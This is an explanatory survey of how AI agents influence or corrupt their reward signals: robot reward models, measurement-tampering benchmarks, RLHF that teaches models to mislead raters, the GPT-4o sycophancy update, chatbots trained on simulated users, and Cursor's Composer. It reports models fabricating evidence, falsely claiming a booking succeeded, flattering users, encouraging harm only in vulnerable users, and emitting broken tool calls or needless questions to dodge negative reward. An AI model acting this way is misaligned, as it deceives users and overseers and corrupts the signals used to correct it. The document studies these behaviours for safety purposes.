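| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
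| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

So a learned reward can work quite well, but a worse one can waste most of the training. These figures don't distinguish rewards for the wrong thing from rewards that were too noisy to learn from.

Liang and colleagues counted false successes while training an arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They scored the attempts with either their own Robometer or a smaller RoboReward model. During training, RoboReward scored 6 real successes and 45 failures as successes, often giving a full score when the arm handled some other object. Robometer scored 18 real successes and no failures as successes. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

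It's surprising that the arm improved at all when 88% of its apparent successes were false. One likely reason is that RoboReward also scored progress along the way, which could still carry useful information. On a second task, putting corn into a pot and then covering it, there was no improvement. RoboReward often passed attempts that dropped the corn near the pot, and the trained arm went on dropping it in various parts of the dish rack. (Liang and colleagues were testing a rival's model against their own, in a setting where wrong objects were within easy reach, so 88% is no estimate of what is typical.)

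Robometer's clean record did not hold up everywhere. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran the resulting policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
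| True completion, read from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |

True completion is a secure reward because it is based on each drawer's actual position in the simulator. The arm got better at the task with either reward, but its chance of opening the wrong drawer nearly tripled with Robometer and hardly rose with true completion. The gap between the two rewards in wrong-drawer failures was 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain.

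Someone who checked only the success rate would have thought this training went well. Checking the reward model's overall accuracy wouldn't have helped much either. Given one random success and one random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that made no progress. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. In a related test with simpler policies, 89% of wrong-drawer failures met the success threshold that Robometer's developers recommend, compared with only 73% of real successes.

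Lee and colleagues had found in simulation that more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and concluded that accuracy on held-out recordings is a useful guide. That is compatible with the drawer result, since a more accurate model can raise the success rate while one error becomes more common. Luo and colleagues' test is meant to detect such errors before training. Someone runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and compares each outcome's average score with the average for all attempts. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the formula predicts that training will make wrong-drawer failures more common. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they were made before training.

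To fix this, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started after each simulated attempt, rendered the picture again, and used Robometer to score the new picture. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and on the physical arm wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, with success at 18.3%. This only works when training happens in a simulator, because putting a real drawer back requires physically moving it.

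Whether opening the wrong drawer is tampering or gaming depends on what the designer thought the rule was, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. The engineer has the same problem either way, and isolating the reward computer does nothing to solve it.

General-purpose models have had the same problem when used as judges. Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a model's rating of the video as the only reward. The robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge rated progress as high when the robot had made little. With SOLE-R1, which the team built for this purpose, robots reached 50% on 24 tasks, and the failures more often came from scores that varied too little to learn from. Leaving failed attempts out of SOLE-R1's training data made false successes much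 more common.

Even a good classifier makes errors that a robot could learn to exploit. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robots partly on imagined video, and its classifier judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly. In 24 of its 32 errors, it marked a failed attempt as a success, which amounts to about 11% of the 224 failures. For the final evaluation, the researchers used the simulator's own success signal and preset criteria on the real robots instead of the classifier.

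### When every sensor agrees

Designers can add more sensors when one is unreliable, but an agent might fool all of them at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for studying this problem, each with several measurements of one outcome. In the simplest, a short program may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks cover the shine, hardness and printed description of what is left. In one example, the diamond is gone, but all three checks report a diamond because a rock of equal hardness is in its place and the program has rewritten the shine and description checks.

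The task is to tell such fake positives from real ones without correct labels for the hard cases. The designers have a set of easy examples in which they know the measurements are reliable. Roger and colleagues' best general method used failed tampering as a clue. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests tampering, from cases where the measurements were known to be reliable. Finally, they applied this classifier to the cases where every measurement was positive.

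The method worked well on the diamonds and fairly well on stories about an AI that fakes its profits. It did badly on the most realistic collection, where the task was to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct. No method there closed much of the gap to a classifier trained on the right answers. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) repeated the method on the first two collections, and it ranked a real positive above a fake one 98.5% and 96.1% of the time, respectively. A new method that ignored the untrusted measurements came within one percentage point of that result on the diamonds, which could make it useful against an agent that leaves no failed attempts behind.

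The researchers wrote or generated the examples in these benchmarks rather than training an agent to tamper, so the scores are weak evidence about tampering that emerges from optimisation. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Roger's team later described the problem as a special case of training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. A commenter on the team's announcement, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. That seems right for a task like giving good advice, but it is less of a worry for a drawer, which can have a switch on it.

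### Learning from a fixed record

Another way to protect the channel is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from data collected beforehand. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a security measure. The agent can't move a camera in existing recordings or search for new states that fool the classifier.

An offline learner can still learn from errors already in the record. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) notes that when a robot's success detector passes a failed attempt, the attempt enters the training set as a positive example. A learner that maximises recorded reward may then reproduce it. Liang and colleagues trained an arm on fixed recordings of good and bad attempts. Training with RoboReward's scores worked only about as well as training with a reward given only at the end of the task, partly because the scores were often high for bad attempts.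 False successes are also hard to remove from the record afterwards. In the 2026 study of silent failures, the robot's own motion data could separate real from false successes in simulation, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which real sensors would not detect.

Kumar and colleagues also expect realistic deployments of offline learning to alternate between collecting data, training on it and acting, which lets the agent influence its feedback one round later. Suppose each round of training makes both kinds of success ten times as likely relative to failure. The robot that starts with 1% real and 2% false successes then has 8% real and 16% false after one round. If the engineers record those attempts and train on them, the figures rise to 25% and 50%, and after a third round to 32% and 65%. False successes increase even though the data in each round was fixed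 before training began. If the arm also knocked the camera askew during the first collection, every later recording would have the same fault.

The pause between rounds gives the engineers a chance to check results at the workbench. By then two in three passing attempts are false, so someone who inspects five of them at random has less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding only real successes.

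## Can an agent influence the people who rate it?

Yes, and ordinary training can teach it to. No instrument measures whether advice was good, so developers ask people to rate it, and the agent's behavior can make their ratings wrong. An agent can raise its ratings by misleading people about its work, by pleasing them in ways that don't serve them, or by changing what they want. These problems need different remedies, because better information helps a misled rater but does little for one who knows what they are getting and likes it.

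### How a judgement becomes a reward

In the simplest arrangement, a person scores each attempt and the score is the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considered this too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. It instead trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and used those predictions as the agent's reward.

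Their raters watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The reward model gives each clip a total, r₁ or r₂, and the method assumes that

P(rater prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If two clips have equal totals, raters are expected to choose each one half the time. If one clip's total is higher by 1, they are expected to choose it 73% of the time. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Developers now use the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots, with raters comparing written replies instead of clips.

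Christiano and colleagues accounted for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but they did not account for raters whom the agent has fooled or charmed. If raters keep choosing charming replies, the reward model learns to score charm highly.

A reward model is trained to predict raters' judgments. An agent training against a fixed reward model can exploit the model's weaknesses, but it can't influence anyone. It can influence people when they rate its output, either to update the reward model or to judge whether the training worked. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training stopped agents from exploiting errors in the reward model. New comparisons help when the model mispredicts the raters' judgments, but they don't fix mistakes in the judgments themselves.

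### Work that only looks right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so raters watching the video thought it was grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. This case was easy because anyone who could see the depth could tell whether the grasp was real.

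In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied work that is harder to check. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests that came with the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

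Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
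|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

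The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. But those programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of them. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence. The original's was sometimes nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself.

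The reward in the programming task came from tests rather than people, so that result shows that gaming two easy tests can carry over to tests that people write themselves. In the question task, the reward was derived from human judgements. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

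The models were small, and an evaluator with an afternoon to spend would presumably catch more. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on it. Spot checks by developers also offer little protection, since developers can be misled in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update

An agent can also raise its ratings by pleasing its raters, without misleading them about its work. A language model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or flatter them when honesty would serve them better. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

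OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how several reward signals score a model's replies during training for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

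This early assessment was published a week after the release. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The problem got through testing partly because the most realistic test relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. This was an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the test users seemed to like the new model. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called that decision wrong.

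The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to excessive focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

It is debatable whether this was tampering, because a thumbs-up doesn't show why someone liked an answer. If people already liked agreement before they used the model, their thumbs-up accurately reflected what they liked but measured the wrong thing, and the model was gaming the reward. If the flattery made them think better of the same advice, the model was tampering by distorting their judgement.

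### How a slight preference grows

Training can make a model agree with users much more often even when raters only slightly prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the type of training described earlier for the robot arm, which multiplies the probability of each output by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model's formula then scores agreement only 0.2 higher. If the original model agrees in 20% of its replies and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time.

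This example gives every agreeing reply the same score. In general, Shapira and colleagues prove that light training increases sycophancy if, among the replies the original model would write, the agreeing ones score higher on average. With heavier training, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing replies score lower on average. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, score gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

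### Do people prefer flattery?

On average, people seem to prefer sycophantic replies, though the size of the preference depends on the comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. They still trusted their model more and, according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), rated its replies about 9% higher in quality.

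In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. So some people can distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice, but a single thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two they are rating.

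More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first stayed correct 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference. If the pattern holds, a model would lose more in user ratings by becoming franker than it would gain by flattering users more.

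Ratings from real use are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Some users do resist flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes people who stopped trusting ChatGPT's opinion of their work because it praised everything, although others found the support valuable. People reported a problem with trust in only about 1.3% of the discussions it studied, but those who hadn't noticed the flattery wouldn't have reported one.

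### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on its users' approval. Other language models played the users, because an experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected those with especially good or bad feedback, and retrained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones.

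The four settings cover all three kinds of influence. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, got an error that the user couldn't see, and learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In two others, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, or agreement with their politics, and the chatbot learned to provide both. These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

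The fourth setting comes closest to changing what people want. Users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and it involves a single decision rather than a lasting change in taste. But it shows that a system can learn to influence a user now to get better ratings later in the conversation.

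The most worrying result came when Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use setting with only 2% "gameable" users, meaning people the chatbot could influence to give good feedback by behaving harmfully. The other 98% rated such behaviour badly. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from cues in their background and encouraged only them to use drugs, while giving everyone else proper advice. It had to treat the two groups differently to get the highest total reward.

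A small target group also makes the problem hard to find. Someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2% of users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers had one of the chatbots write out its reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

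Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how many real people would do the same. The experiments do show that if a few such people exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them, a model can learn to identify them during training.

### Whose preferences should count?

Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage drug use, whatever its user says, but it is harder to say what went wrong when the user is sincerely happy with the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling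 fine about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

They describe such cases with a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to the usual states and actions a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how a person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

next state and next θ depend on (state, θ, action)

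reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)

An ordinary MDP has one reward function and therefore a best policy. Here the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another, and there may be no policy that is best under every θ.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores +100. If each showing is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the AI's total returns to zero on the second showing and becomes positive on the third. Any system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him.

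Counting only Bob's original preferences avoids this but creates other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

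Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and none escapes such problems:

| Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change them, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| Those the person had at the start | The person can't change their mind, or gets a life they come to hate |
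| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on these, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the only policy left is to do nothing |
| Those at each moment, but the AI looks only one step ahead | Quick tricks still work, and the AI is less capable |
| A set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
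| All that the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the AI's policy to inaction | One dissenting set can block everything |

Kumar and colleagues define true feedback for the personal assistant by the user's preferences before any manipulation. RLHF as developers usually apply it is close to the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't clearly avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing over a longer period takes account of delayed harms, such as people losing trust in a system that keeps tricking them, but also gives the system more time to benefit from changing their preferences. Long-term ratings should therefore help against flattery that people grow tired of, but much less against influence that they come to like.

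Influence is often welcome. People go to teachers and therapists to change how they think, and Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They propose the rule in the last row partly for this reason. It would allow reading lessons if the pupil favoured them both before and after. But it would prevent a therapist from helping a heavy drinker quit if the drinker doesn't currently want to.

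We also can't distinguish teaching from manipulation by the reward values alone. If we keep Bob's rewards but replace the conspiracy theories with difficult music that he hates at first and later loves, the same policy looks like education. The difference seems to depend on whether he would have agreed to the change. The model can't record that directly, because its reward functions score events and not changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding judgements about these changes, but a designer would still have to decide whether Bob's agreement counts if the AI talked him into it.

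## What happens when the reward comes from users' logged behaviour?

Few people rate a chatbot's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart emoji. But all users leave a record of clicks, deletions and follow-up questions, which a company can turn into a reward without asking anyone for a rating. The agent can then affect its reward by changing what users do or by changing which of their actions end up in the training data.

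### From a keystroke to a number

Code completion is a simple case. As a programmer types, a model suggests the next few lines, and the programmer presses Tab to accept them.

The client, the program on the user's computer, has to record what the user did. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source coding assistant that its developers modified for this purpose. The assistant reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. If a programmer studies a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it, the assistant reports it as rejected. Short suggestions therefore have an advantage unrelated to their quality, because they take less time to read.

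Filters then drop some of the records, such as failed requests or suspected bots. The company has to match each surviving action to the model output that caused it, which can be hard. A programmer may delete a function because it was wrong or because the plan changed. Finally, the company combines the signals into a number. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for the completion model in Cursor, a popular coding tool. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

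0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The model that Cursor trained with a more complicated version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. Here the agent affected which records existed, by not making suggestions, and that was what Cursor wanted.

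### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor also has a coding agent, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. (The company's product has been called Grok Build since November 2026; Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026.) In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can imitate a computer much better than the person using it. Training on live use avoids that problem because the users are real.

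Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the training method works best on data from the version of the model it is adjusting. Even with fresh data, the rewards are a noisy signal, so progress requires large batches.

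Like the robot that alternated between collecting data and training on it, Composer is trained in rounds. Each version trains on a fixed batch of data that the previous version helped produce, and the rounds are only hours apart.

Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. But lasting edits are better evidence than a thumbs-up, since a programmer has some reason to remove code that doesn't work.

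The agent can still influence the evidence that users' logged behaviour provides. Suppose users make 100 requests, Composer edits code for all of them, and 70 of the edits last. Now suppose it declines the 30 riskiest requests, 12 of which would have led to lasting edits. It then makes 70 edits and 58 of them last, so the share that lasts rises from 70% to 83%, but users end up with 12 fewer lasting edits. Something like this happened during Composer's training.

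### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, for example to open a file. An invalid call doesn't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which looks like ordinary data cleaning. Composer then learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

Suppose users bring 100 hard tasks, and a success scores 1 and a failure −1. If Composer succeeds at 20 and fails at 80, its average reward is −0.6. If it instead breaks a tool call on 60 of the tasks it would have failed, only 40 records remain, half of them successes. The average rises to 0, although Composer has still helped with only 20 tasks.

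Cursor doesn't explain how training could teach this when a discarded example can't reinforce anything. The likely mechanism is that training on the failures that aren't discarded makes honest attempts at hard tasks less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, the lost probability would shift to responses that never get a score, since training never pushes those down.

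Something similar happens with answers that run too long. Some developers leave answers that hit the length limit out of training, since a cut-off answer is hard to judge fairly. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), the more of these answers the researchers excluded, the faster the model's answers grew and the closer they came to the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites another team that saw answers grow too quickly for this reason, though results elsewhere were mixed. In small trials, Cursor found no benefit from excluding overlong answers, and it kept them in.

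The broken tool calls were tampering. A task had failed, and the model's own output stopped the learner from receiving a failure signal that an undisturbed channel would have delivered. Cursor evidently didn't intend the filter as a judgment on broken calls, because its fix was to count them as failures. If it had, this would be reward gaming, since the filter was part of the reward as Cursor had written it and the code ran exactly as written.

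### Questions instead of edits

Cursor derives part of Composer's reward from the edits Composer makes. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, Composer was never penalized for asking too many questions. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

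The completion model's reward has the same structure, giving zero when the model suggests nothing. This works for completion because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But when someone asks Composer to fix a bug and it replies with a question, the bug still needs fixing.

Composer's questions were a case of reward gaming. The log correctly recorded that Composer had asked a question and made no edit, but the rule gave the wrong reward for that. The classification isn't clear-cut, because asking a question also changes what evidence will exist. Nobody can delete an edit that Composer never made, so the penalty is missing, as it was with the broken calls. The broken calls did produce evidence of failure, which Cursor's software discarded, so an engineer could find them by comparing the raw logs with the training data. That comparison would show nothing wrong with the questions.

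### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. In live training, "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", because real users are trying to get work done and will notice when the model cheats.

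This argument has some merit, because a user who is fed up can complain or switch to another product, and a simulated environment has no equivalent. But it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward left out users' frustration. People who got broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. People who got needless questions may have been annoyed too, but the reward kept favouring questions until staff noticed that the editing rate was changing.

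So monitoring caught the questions, and monitoring also works in simulations. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor's researchers noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal, and they could add rewards to discourage these habits. Real users make cheating harder to sustain only if their complaints reach the developers by a route that the cheating doesn't block.

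The short cycle makes gradual changes harder to spot. If each new version edited code 1% less often than the last, the difference between consecutive versions would not look alarming. But at five hours per version, a week would produce about 33 versions, and the editing rate would fall by 28%. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline, if someone had thought to measure the editing rate.

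Cursor expects user feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer jobs. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user who returns after several hours will judge a finished piece of work rather than one edit.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised its Copilot completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began counting the characters that users accepted and kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead made its completions longer by padding them with comments, which GitHub then penalised. A programmer might well accept a padded completion because the code in it works, so a log of acceptances wouldn't necessarily show the problem.

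### Recommenders that change their audience

A coding agent mostly affects which records exist, but a recommender system, which picks the articles or videos a person sees, may also change the person. Suppose a company judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what people like or by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, in this case its users. The algorithm can cause this change by shifting individuals' interests or by leading some kinds of people to leave.

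Training a recommender myopically, so that it considers only the next click (γ = 0), is an obvious precaution, but it doesn't always stop the recommender from learning to change its users. The reward for changing a user comes later, so a myopic learner shouldn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden", meaning that the behaviour would raise performance but the learner doesn't learn it. They show that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive, so that the learner does learn the behaviour.

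Their test is a game that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 0.5 more reward on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, so a myopic agent should defect. But an agent that always cooperates would do better over time, receiving 0 per step compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Cooperating represents investing in a change to the environment, so an agent that cooperates fails the test.

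Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher and got copied. Large populations often failed.

Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed in three of five runs without any such selection, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperating just after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and defecting just after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection, so setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores the future.

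Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. They stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase the shift.

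Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This mostly worked in the game but failed on the news site. The failure matters because companies often select among trained models themselves. A company that trains several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever gets the most clicks is using a weak form of population-based training, even if every version was myopic.

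### Thirty articles

A recommender that plans ahead has a direct incentive to change users' behaviour in ways that increase its later reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

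One of their users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average if those chances stayed the same. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to push the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article to its limit of 75%. Those eight get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 left-wing articles get 16.5, so a system rewarded for clicks gets 17.3 by annoying the user first.

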